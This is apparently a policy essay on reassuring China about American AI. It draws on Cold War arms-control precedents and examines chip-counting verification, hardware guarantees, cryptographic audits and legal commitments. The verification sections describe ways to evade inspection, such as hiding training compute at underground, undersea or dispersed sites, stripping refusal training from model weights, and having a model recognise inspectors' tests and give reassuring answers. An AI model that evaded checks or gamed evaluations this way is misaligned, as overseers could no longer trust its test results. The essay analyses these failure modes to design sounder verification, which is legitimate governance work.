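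On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000, a tenth of the total, within two years, whatever NATO did. *U.N. Address* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) records that he also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991. Across Europe as a whole, he promised to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. An army needs tank divisions to invade, so these cuts reduced the Soviet ability to attack more than one would expect from the number of soldiers alone.

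Gorbachev also took risks at home. He hid the size of the cuts from most of the Politburo, and resentment among officers who lost their posts contributed to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

American intelligence analysts had not expected any of this. Two weeks before Gorbachev's speech, they predicted in a top-secret estimate that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO. They also dismissed in advance any unilateral reduction the Soviets might announce, because they thought it would really be a reorganisation to make Soviet units better at fighting a long war.

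American reactions to Gorbachev's speech were divided. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called it "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle". The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts "encouraging but vague" and noted that the Soviet bloc would still have large advantages. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Alan Cranston, a leading Senate Democrat, hoped the Cold War would end but wanted to see "exactly what the Soviets do" before discussing American withdrawals.

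The new president, George H. W. Bush, chose advisers who were more suspicious than Reagan's. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as "largely rhetorical flourish". Some in the administration thought Gorbachev was trying to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. Bush spent four months reviewing policy and changed little. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in May 1989 he challenged Moscow to "open the ledgers" and publish an honest defence budget.

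Bush was right that Gorbachev was hiding something. In November 1988 Gorbachev had told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, and that his foreign policy would "go to hell" if the world found out. But he hid the figure because it would have made his peaceful policy look insincere, not because he was planning an attack.

Later events did more to persuade the doubters. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and that autumn Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall rather than send in the army. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, more than six years after Gorbachev took office.

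The National Security Archive argues that Bush wasted at least a year, because Soviet records show that Gorbachev was ready for deep cuts in early 1989. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's adviser, called 1989 "The Lost Year". The records suggest that Gorbachev was sincere, but Bush's advisers could not read them at the time, and Soviet forces in Europe would have outnumbered NATO's even after the promised cuts. Their caution was reasonable in December 1988 but became harder to defend as the withdrawals went ahead.

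Observers also disagreed about why Gorbachev was making concessions. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, in the Los Angeles Times, presented them as a way to deprive the West of its enemy while the Soviet Union recovered. The German commentator Bertram (1988) wrote in *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength* that they showed both the weakness of an economy that could not afford its army and the strength of Gorbachev's authority. If weakness was the main reason, the cuts were less informative about his goals, but they still left him less able to attack.

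### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate still had not approved the treaty in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact.

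The accusation rested partly on flawed estimates of the size of Soviet tests. American analysts calculated these from seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, where the ground is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger than one of the same size in Nevada. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine report that the government later corrected for this, but by only about half as much as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Soviet tests just under the legal limit could therefore appear to exceed it.

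The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement, so the two governments agreed to try both methods on one test in each country.

American specialists worked for months at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, one of the most secret places in the country. The experiment cost the American side about $25 million and the Soviet side about 20 million roubles, according to Soviet press reports translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988).

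The Nevada test, on 17 August, embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'". Both readings were consistent with a legal test, since CORRTEX can be off by about 30 percent.

Neither side gave up its preferred method. After the second test, on 14 September, the White House announced that the experiments had shown how well CORRTEX worked (Reagan Library, 1988). Igor Palenykh, the chief Soviet negotiator, wanted to combine the methods but rely mainly on seismic measurement. The two sides still agreed on new rules for checking tests, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990.

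Participants remember the experiment as a breakthrough. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Van der Vink and Paine, who supported a complete test ban, see it as part of a diplomatic detour. They argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX, and that opponents of a ban promoted CORRTEX because it was useless for detecting secret tests. Both accounts may be right, since the detour could still have brought the scientists together.

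Neither side learned much about the other's intentions from the experiment. On the day of the Nevada test, the White House insisted that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. TASS complained that the Soviets wanted to end testing and the Americans only wanted to monitor it.

### Why Gorbachev succeeded

| Signal | Did it weaken the signaller's power to attack? | Was it repeated? | What could the other side check? | Who was stronger? |
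|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only at the last stage | No | Nothing until the authority existed | The United States in nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union in ground forces |
| End of biological weapons | A little | Once, for toxins | The destruction of known stocks, but not the absence of secret ones | The United States, in the Soviet General Staff's view |
| Gorbachev's concessions | Yes | Yes, for six years | Missiles, tanks and troops | The Soviet Union in ground forces in Europe, but its economy was failing |
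| Joint Verification Experiment | No | One test in each country | The size of those two tests | Roughly equal |

Gorbachev's concessions had every feature that should make a signal convincing, so it is unclear which one mattered most to his success. The failed attempts offer some evidence. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was easy to check, because seismometers abroad would have picked up any large explosion, but he gave up little by stopping, and it persuaded few people. Nixon gave up real weapons, but he still had thousands of nuclear ones, and nobody could prove that he had no secret laboratories. A convincing signal seems to need both a real loss of military power and a way for the rival to see it.

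Repetition helped because each step made deception a less plausible explanation. A Soviet leader who wanted only to fool the West might have signed one treaty, but he would have been very unlikely to let Eastern Europe go. This fits Kydd's theory of how trustworthy states reassure each other.

The audiences also differed. American newspapers, senators and allies argued openly about Gorbachev, so officials who distrusted him had to defend their view. In the Soviet Union, a few agencies controlled what leaders knew about American biology. Xi's government is more like the Soviet one, so even a convincing American signal might be distorted before it reached him.

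### From warheads to software

The comparison with Gorbachev fails because his country was in decline, while American AI is improving. He gave up forces the Soviet Union already had, but Chinese planners worry about the power AI may give the United States later. If Washington gave up some capability today, better models might soon make up for the loss. The American position is closer to Baruch's in 1946, when the United States offered to give up its atomic weapons only after the Soviet Union had lost the chance to build its own. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same flaw.

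Sceptics could say that Gorbachev cut his forces because an exhausted Soviet Union needed a rest, but they could not say this of a country that accepted a serious loss while it was ahead. Countries rarely do so, however. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of other missiles after the INF Treaty. It isn't obvious what the United States would use in place of advanced AI.

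Giving up software is also much harder to prove. A country that destroys a missile in front of inspectors needs a factory and considerable time to replace it, but a company could delete a model in front of Chinese inspectors and restore it from a copy that evening. AI also resembles biology, where the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, depending mostly on what its staff intend. Inspectors could count data centres and chips, but the count would not show what the chips were doing.

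The Joint Verification Experiment looks easier to copy. Brundage often draws on it and wants pilot projects that start with companies' AI systems. He thinks that militaries might eventually test one another's. The 1988 experiment addressed a dispute over how to measure underground nuclear explosions against a limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted 14 years earlier. Brundage describes it as a trial of whether anyone could detect such explosions, but seismologists could already detect explosions of that size from anywhere in the world. The United States and China have not agreed on a limit for AI, or on a unit in which to express one. A secret training run in Virginia would also produce no seismic signal for China to detect.

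The United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating for most of a decade because it measured Soviet nuclear tests with a formula made for American tests in Nevada's rock. A safety test designed around American AI models could misjudge Chinese models in the same way, and one designed around Chinese models is just as likely to misjudge American ones.

AI may also leave leaders less time to reconsider. Bush's four-month review did little military harm, because the balance of tanks and missiles changed slowly. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, a review of the same length in Beijing would use up a third to two-thirds of it.

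## What inspection could and could not show

To assure Beijing that American AI does not threaten China's survival, an inspector would have to confirm two claims. The first is that the systems Americans have disclosed can't threaten China's survival, or that Americans won't use them that way. The second is that Americans have no undisclosed powerful systems. Patell and Guest consider both claims difficult to verify.

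It is harder to prove that the United States has no undisclosed systems, because that claim is negative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it lacks one. Nixon likewise could not demonstrate that the United States had no secret biological laboratories.

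Inspectors can get around part of this problem by counting something that every secret project would need. If they know how much of it exists, they can add up the declared uses and see how much is left over. For AI, the best candidate is computing power. Data and algorithms fit on a few drives, and electricity has too many other uses, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

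Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, build their scheme on this idea. A company or government would declare its large collections of chips and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to make four checks:

1. The declared work really took place as described.
2. The declared work followed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
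4. There are no large hidden collections of chips.

A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in known data centres but only 30 percent of hidden sites, a sensible cheat would build a hidden site, and the stronger checks on known data centres would not stop it.

### Counting chips

The chip supply chain helps inspectors because it is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could follow a random sample of the factories' chips from manufacture to destruction. They would also have to track down chips sold before inspections began.

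Beijing would rely on records from Taiwan and from companies that depend heavily on American customers. The count would also need to be very accurate. If the factories had made 10 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 98 percent of them, 200,000 would still be missing, which might be enough for a secret frontier model.

Some location checks could work without a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The method is meant to help the US government find smuggled chips, though the paper suggests that export controls could also serve as a trial for later international agreements. For China to use the method, American chips would have to answer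 servers that the Chinese government trusted, and it would still reveal nothing about unregistered chips.

### How big would a secret project have to be?

Suppose a secret training run needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations and had to finish in 90 days. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days, each chip would do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the project would need about 160,000 chips. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use, the chips alone would cost nearly $5 billion.

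They would also need around 210 megawatts of power, based on the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. There are few places to look for a site that big. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, though this probably misses some company-owned and Chinese ones.

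A determined government could still try to hide the site. It could generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on this scale. It could put the chips underground, though seismic sensors might pick up activity there that satellites can't see. It could also put them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would have a good chance of detecting it during construction. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, because lorries and workers come and go from such buildings anyway.

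The run could also be slower or more spread out. If the project could wait 360 days, it would need only 40,000 chips. If it divided the original 160,000 among 100 sites, each site would have 1,600 chips and use about 2 megawatts. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, and at these smaller sizes their steady power use resembles that of large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. Splitting a run this way used to be inefficient, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that the loss of efficiency will soon be very small.

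Cheating also gets easier over time, because chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years, the same run would need about 50 megawatts instead of 210. If better algorithms also cut the number of operations to a tenth, it would need only 5 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt line. Baker and colleagues accept that no inspection scheme can enforce a fixed limit forever. They think inspectors can instead monitor the newest capabilities, so that governments have time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

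The calculation doesn't apply to a model that Americans have already trained. Copying it takes minutes, and a copy can run on a rack or two of servers. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on a much smaller scale. An intelligence agency with 1,000 chips and a copy of a commercial model could look for weaknesses in Chinese networks without coming near the threshold.

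Counting chips could make it expensive and risky to secretly train a much larger model than anyone else's, at least for a few years. That matters to Beijing if a decisive advantage would require such a model, but not if existing models would be enough.

### What the chips are doing

A satellite can show how big a data centre is, and perhaps how much heat it gives off, but not whether a hospital or a navy is using the chips inside. Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation alone can't verify compliance with rules on AI development. Inspectors would also need evidence from inside the building.

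The record of a training run is one source of evidence. As a model trains, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of it and notes which data came next. Inspectors repeat the training for randomly chosen intervals between snapshots, using computers they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. If a developer had faked 2 percent of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 200 intervals would have a 98 percent chance of picking at least one fake. They might not recognise it, however, because researchers have found ways to forge plausible records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes this kind of check as requiring research and development.

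A perfect record of one run also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors could install power meters and other sensors and compare the readings with what the declared work should have needed. Such estimates are imprecise. If inspectors could account for the work of a million chips to within 1 percent, the work of up to 10,000 chips could go unexplained. A narrower margin would produce more false alarms, and American companies would have to answer accusations about work they had never done.

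#### Chips that vouch for themselves

Inspectors would get more precise evidence if the chips kept their own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could attach a digital signature to each result, certifying the code and data that produced it. Another feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted while an approved program works on it, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Some leading AI chips already have versions of both features. Britain's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to test AI safety in a pilot with Anthropic.

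Inspection between rivals is much harder than a pilot between friends. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips in 2020, and that researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's comparable features in 2024. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

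An American company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips, which would be a further problem for Beijing. Examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it, so Chinese engineers could take samples apart but could never fully check the chips in use.

#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Devices separate from the AI chips could avoid some of these difficulties. American and Chinese engineers could design a simple one together, build it in an older factory that both sides could watch, and attach it to existing chips. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, are the best-known proposal of this kind. In recent versions, the device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with what the company declared. Earlier versions focused more on sealing the chips in a tamper-proof case that would disable them if they broke an agreed rule.

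The locking version would give Beijing more than information, because even a hidden data centre would soon become useless if every chip needed a regular licence to keep running. But Americans would fear that China could use the same mechanism to shut down their industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspectors see each licence without being able to refuse it. Related proposals would require every party's digital signature before a large training run could begin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has built a prototype and that it is unclear what should happen if one of the parties doesn't respond.

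Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy some external devices after a few months of concentrated effort, although a whole inspection system would take years. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that FlexHEGs alone may need "several years". Baker and colleagues add that the strongest versions would require companies to redesign the equipment around their chips. The longer estimates look more realistic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a June 2026 conference paper, offers only a schematic design for a device that records a data centre's internal traffic.

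### People who might talk

Inspectors could start interviewing people much sooner, because interviews require no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, 85 of them "core", and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent if 287 people knew, but only 18 percent if 20 did.

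Baker and colleagues propose a programme in which employees could confidentially read what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, so a company couldn't easily keep a worried engineer away from the inspectors. Brundage would add rewards for reporting violations, modelled on the bounties American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. He warns that a badly designed scheme could tempt people to invent violations or give away dangerous technology.

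These methods would work better on companies than on armies. An American engineer who told a foreign inspector about a classified project could go to prison under current law, and many engineers would think it disloyal even if a treaty made it legal. A secret project would also choose its staff carefully, and would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Interviewers might catch some liars through inconsistencies in their stories, but a small, disciplined group could prepare for the interviews.

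China's intelligence services can look for violations without American permission, but a spy's report is hard to use in public because publishing the evidence may expose the spy.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: secure chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They hope each could eventually detect violations on its own. If each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the six together would have a 95 percent chance. In practice, a violation that escaped one layer would often escape others too. For example, 20 loyal people at a small hidden site might evade whistleblowers, interviewers and every device in the declared data centres.

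### A model doesn't have one purpose

Even a complete list of American AI systems, with an accurate record of how companies made them, would not show what the systems are for. Nuclear inspectors can infer something about purpose from enrichment, because uranium for power stations is usually enriched to no more than 5 percent and uranium for bombs to about 90 percent. AI has no equivalent measure. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help them design poisons, and one that finds diseased crops in satellite images may, with some further training, find missile launchers.

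Inspectors could test what a model refuses to do, for example by asking it to plan an attack on China's power grid. But Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The inspectors would therefore need to know that nobody had retrained the model since the test, or retrained a copy of it. A dishonest developer might also recognise the inspectors' questions and arrange for reassuring answers.

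Inspectors would learn more from testing whether a model can do dangerous things than whether it is willing to. If it couldn't plan an attack on a power grid even with its developer's help, removing its safeguards wouldn't matter much. But many dangerous abilities come with general intelligence, so a developer would have to suppress them and might lose useful ones as well. The model could also help build a successor without the same limits, so a guarantee would have to carry over from each generation of AI to the next, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

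Chinese leaders care most about what the American armed forces might do, and that is where inspection is weakest. Harack and colleagues rated how verifiable several kinds of agreement were in 2025 and how verifiable they might be after five years of serious work. They thought rules for computing in data centres could go from unverifiable to verifiable, but rules for AI in weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Weapons are harder to inspect because they move around and no army wants a rival to examine their software.

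### What inspectors would learn by looking

Inspection can also fail because it would reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because transparency conflicts with security. A government has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping its word, but the same information may help an enemy attack it. If no arrangement can reassure one side without endangering the other, both will keep arming, even though they would prefer a deal.

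Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s partly because he feared they would expose the security services that kept him in power. His fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory might learn how to build a better model, or steal one. The leading country has the most to lose from this, and American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models. Chinese planners could also use a full list of data centres to choose bombing targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Commercial data centres are also easy to spot, so listing them would reveal little. Listing secret military ones would reveal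 more, but leaving them out would defeat the purpose of the list.

If inspectors reported that American systems were much more capable than Beijing had thought, they could also make Chinese leaders more likely to consider an attack. Jack Clark described this risk of informing leaders.

### Could inspectors check without seeing?

The usual way to reconcile transparency with security is to have a neutral party do the inspecting. Brundage suggests auditors who would see the evidence and report only whether a claim was true. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for methods to borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear technology to military use. A neutral agency would reduce the risk of theft by Chinese inspectors. But an agency that looks for diversion by checking whether anything is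 missing would not detect that someone had copied a model and used it for war.

Cryptography might let inspectors check some claims without any person seeing the secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing what states and companies want to hide. The scheme that Harack and colleagues worked out in 2025 has four steps:

1. While a model trains, hardware in the American data centre turns the code and data into a short string of characters and gives the string to the inspectors. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data later.
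2. The company sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the string and run the inspectors' tests on it. The company need not see the tests, so it can't prepare for them.
4. Only the result leaves the building, for example "pass" or "fail".

A one-word answer reveals almost nothing about how to build the model, so this scheme could do much to resolve the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. But it doesn't exist yet. Both countries would have to trust every chip in the neutral building, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a building among the main tasks for further research. A trial run could show each side whether the other's instruments worked, as the Joint Verification Experiment did in 1988.

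These proofs protect secrets but can't establish what a government will do. A "pass" means that certain computations followed certain rules, such as a rule that a training run must stay below an agreed size. Nobody has written a test for peaceful purpose that a computer could run, because the purpose depends on orders that officials may not have given yet.

### Which assurances could inspection support?

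| American assurance | Could inspectors confirm it? |
|---|---|
| No training run in a declared data centre exceeded an agreed size | Probably, after several years of work on records, sensors and hardware |
| No secret run exceeded that size | Fairly well for very large runs, but less well as chips and algorithms improve |
| A particular model passed agreed safety tests | Yes, for the version they tested |
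| The armed forces keep AI out of certain weapons | Hardly |
| Nobody will use existing models to threaten China's survival | No |

A limit on scale is the easiest assurance to inspect and exposes the fewest secrets, because inspectors could count the chips and time the training run without learning how the model works. Safety tests would help ease China's fear of accidents, as long as the companies kept using the version that passed.

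Neither assurance addresses Chinese fears that the United States could use AI to threaten Party rule or coerce China over Taiwan, since present models or slightly better ones might be enough for that. But a limit on scale could give Beijing some warning of a breach. The United States would have to gather the chips and power for a far more powerful model, then train it for months. Chinese leaders who trusted the inspectors would have less reason to act on a rumour, because they could expect to see signs of a real breach before the new model was ready.

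## Commitments that have been proposed

Inspectors can't confirm what a future president will do with AI, so most proposals for reassuring Beijing try to limit what he could do or make abuse more expensive. Chinese officials could put four questions to each proposal:

1. Can they see whether Washington is keeping the commitment?
2. Would Washington pay a price for reversing it?
3. Would it outlast a change of government?
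4. Would it hold if the United States became dominant?

Patell and Guest describe several measures that need no new technology. They think each measure would probably be too weak alone, but several together might be enough.

### Respect for sovereignty in AI models

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding to these documents a commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers would then train their models to follow the specifications. If the training worked, a model would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government.

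The Charter binds the United States, but no law requires the AI that American officials use to follow it. A company's public specification does not have to cover a version built for the Pentagon. Patell and Guest therefore want written rules for AI inside the government. Officials who removed the sovereignty guarantee from a model would face audits, few people would have access to the altered model, and any change to the specification would go through a public process. Abuse would still be possible under these rules, but it would be slower and more embarrassing.

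Chinese engineers could read the document and test the public model, but they could not see a classified copy. Washington could also spend heavily on research into making models obey their specifications, but Beijing would learn little from the spending because developers want obedient models anyway.

Taiwan complicates a commitment to respect sovereignty, because the model would have to treat the island either as part of China or as something else. Washington would not use a model that refused to help defend Taiwan, but if the model did help, Beijing would say that it had violated the principle in its specification. The specification would have to address Taiwan's status explicitly, which American officials have avoided doing for half a century.

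A much stronger commitment would permanently build respect for sovereignty into every American AI system and all its successors. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be desirable, even if engineers learned how to do it. Developers need to be able to correct a faulty system, and the same method could also make bad principles permanent.

### Congress, first strikes and covert action

Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean an attack, nuclear or otherwise, meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They want Congress to have more control over the decision to launch one, because American law leaves the president a lot of discretion.

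The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who does so must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Administrations have interpreted both provisions narrowly. Obama's lawyers argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and Trump's argued that strikes on Syria in 2018 were too limited to be war in the constitutional sense. A disarming attack with AI might be over within hours, in which case the 60-day limit would not constrain it.

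Patell and Guest want a law that makes the president consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. The wording of the law would determine which attacks it covered. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill, applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a one-day attack by cyberweapons and drones, because the attack would be too short and might not count as involving members of the armed forces. Congress did not pass that bill or similar ones in 2021 and 2023.

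Covert action, in which the government means to hide its role, has its own rules. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but there are three exceptions:

- In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the congressional leaders of both parties and the senior members of the intelligence committees.
- He can give no advance notice and explain himself later "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have long disputed.
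- After 180 days he can keep the full committees uninformed by telling the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

Patell and Guest point out that these exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day exception, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

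A statute is harder to reverse than a presidential order and would outlast the president who signed it. Beijing could read the statute but not the secret notices to Congress, so it could not tell whether presidents were complying. The main benefit is that a president planning a first strike would have to tell dozens of lawmakers rather than eight, and any of them might object or leak the plan. But many members of Congress are more hostile to China than Trump is, and they might support a disarming strike if it looked safe.

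### Secret weapons

The Pentagon would probably develop its most advanced AI-derived weapons in special access programmes, which protect its most sensitive secrets. The Pentagon can give a programme "waived" status, which lets it leave information out of the usual reports and tell only a few people on each of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest barring this status for AI-derived weapons, or forbidding it by law.

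They also suggest that the Pentagon declare it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the secret programmes, join talks with China. The under secretary would know whether a weapon exists, so his assurances would be more credible than those of an ordinary diplomat, who can sincerely deny that it exists because nobody has told him about it. But the under secretary still couldn't show the Chinese any proof.

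A no-first-strike policy would address the Chinese fear most directly. The president could issue it as a national security memorandum, or the Pentagon could write it into the military's standing rules of engagement. Chinese experts usually ask for a different pledge, never to use nuclear weapons first. Unlike that pledge, a no-first-strike policy would rule out a disarming attack even with cyberweapons or drones, but it might still allow a limited nuclear strike that left China able to retaliate. The next president could cancel the policy with a signature, even in secret, and Beijing would not learn of a breach until the strike happened.

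Appointing officials with a record of restraint would be easier for Beijing to see. The United States would give up little by doing so, but the appointments might have more effect than that suggests, since leaders tend to judge a rival by the people they have met. The effect would last only as long as the officials stayed in office.

#### When a promise sounds like a warning

Announcing any of these measures could alarm Beijing. A Chinese analyst who read that Congress had passed special rules for AI-derived weapons would wonder what Congress knew. Patell and Guest worry particularly that a sudden revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might suggest that the government had learned of new AI capabilities.

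They still expect the benefits of greater openness about secret weapons to outweigh this risk, because new rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming and could just as well concern a lesser weapon. Congress could make the rules less conspicuous by writing them for all new strategic weapons, without singling out AI, and putting them in the annual defence bill. The 2026 bill already called for a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, whose tasks include proposing guardrails against misuse, so a promise of restraint from that committee would look routine.

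### American chips in a third country

Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is escrow, in which a neutral party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise.

Chips make a better deposit than money, because Washington could wait until it had the money back and then break its promise. American companies could keep a large number of chips in a third country indefinitely and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy them. To avoid losing the chips, American forces would have to capture them at the same moment they attacked China, which is harder than only attacking China.

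The United States would have to keep an enormous number of chips abroad. If it doubled its stock of AI chips every year, it could make up the loss of a tenth of them in about two months and the loss of half in a year. But keeping half abroad would make half of America's AI depend on a foreign government, which could threaten to shut it down over a tax dispute. The United States would also have to keep replacing the chips abroad as they became obsolete.

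Even a large deposit might not protect the most important asset, the best US models, because the United States could copy them from the foreign data centre to servers at home before breaking its promise.

Patell and Guest mention that the deposit could keep its value if it consisted of things AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The original Declaration of Independence might qualify, but a president willing to subjugate China could probably bear to lose it.

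### Weapons that can only respond

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields," weapons with built-in limits that stop their owner from using them to attack. A shield might fire only after its sensors detected an enemy attack. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which prevent a launch without the right codes, are a partial precedent. They can stop a rogue officer but not the government that holds the codes.

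China would need to know that the limits were real, that American engineers could not remove them, and that the Pentagon wasn't building unrestricted replacements. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, because otherwise the United States could attack with the rest.

Both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. An American government that wanted to attack could fake a Chinese strike to unlock its own weapons, and China could hide a real strike to keep them locked. When negotiating the conditions for unlocking, each government would push for the ones it secretly knew how to fake.

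A geographic limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Drones that shut down over the Chinese mainland could still sink an invasion fleet near Taiwan, but they could not search for missile launchers in Sichuan. The same limit would make no sense for nuclear missiles, because it would also prevent them from being used to retaliate against China.

Another problem is that a purely defensive weapon can support an attack. A missile defence system that fired only at incoming missiles would meet every criterion for an active shield, but it would also protect the United States from retaliation after a first strike with other weapons, which is one of the things Chinese planners fear most.

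### Automatic penalties and the Iran precedent

Penalties work better if Washington can't talk anyone out of imposing them. Patell and Guest give the toy example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres as soon as sensors detect an American first strike.

They find a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that another was seriously breaking the deal. UN sanctions on Iran would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this "snapback" any permanent member could bring back the old ones by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

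Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The sanctions returned automatically in law, but enforcement still depended on governments that could refuse. The mechanism could punish only Iran, so it was no use against the American withdrawal.

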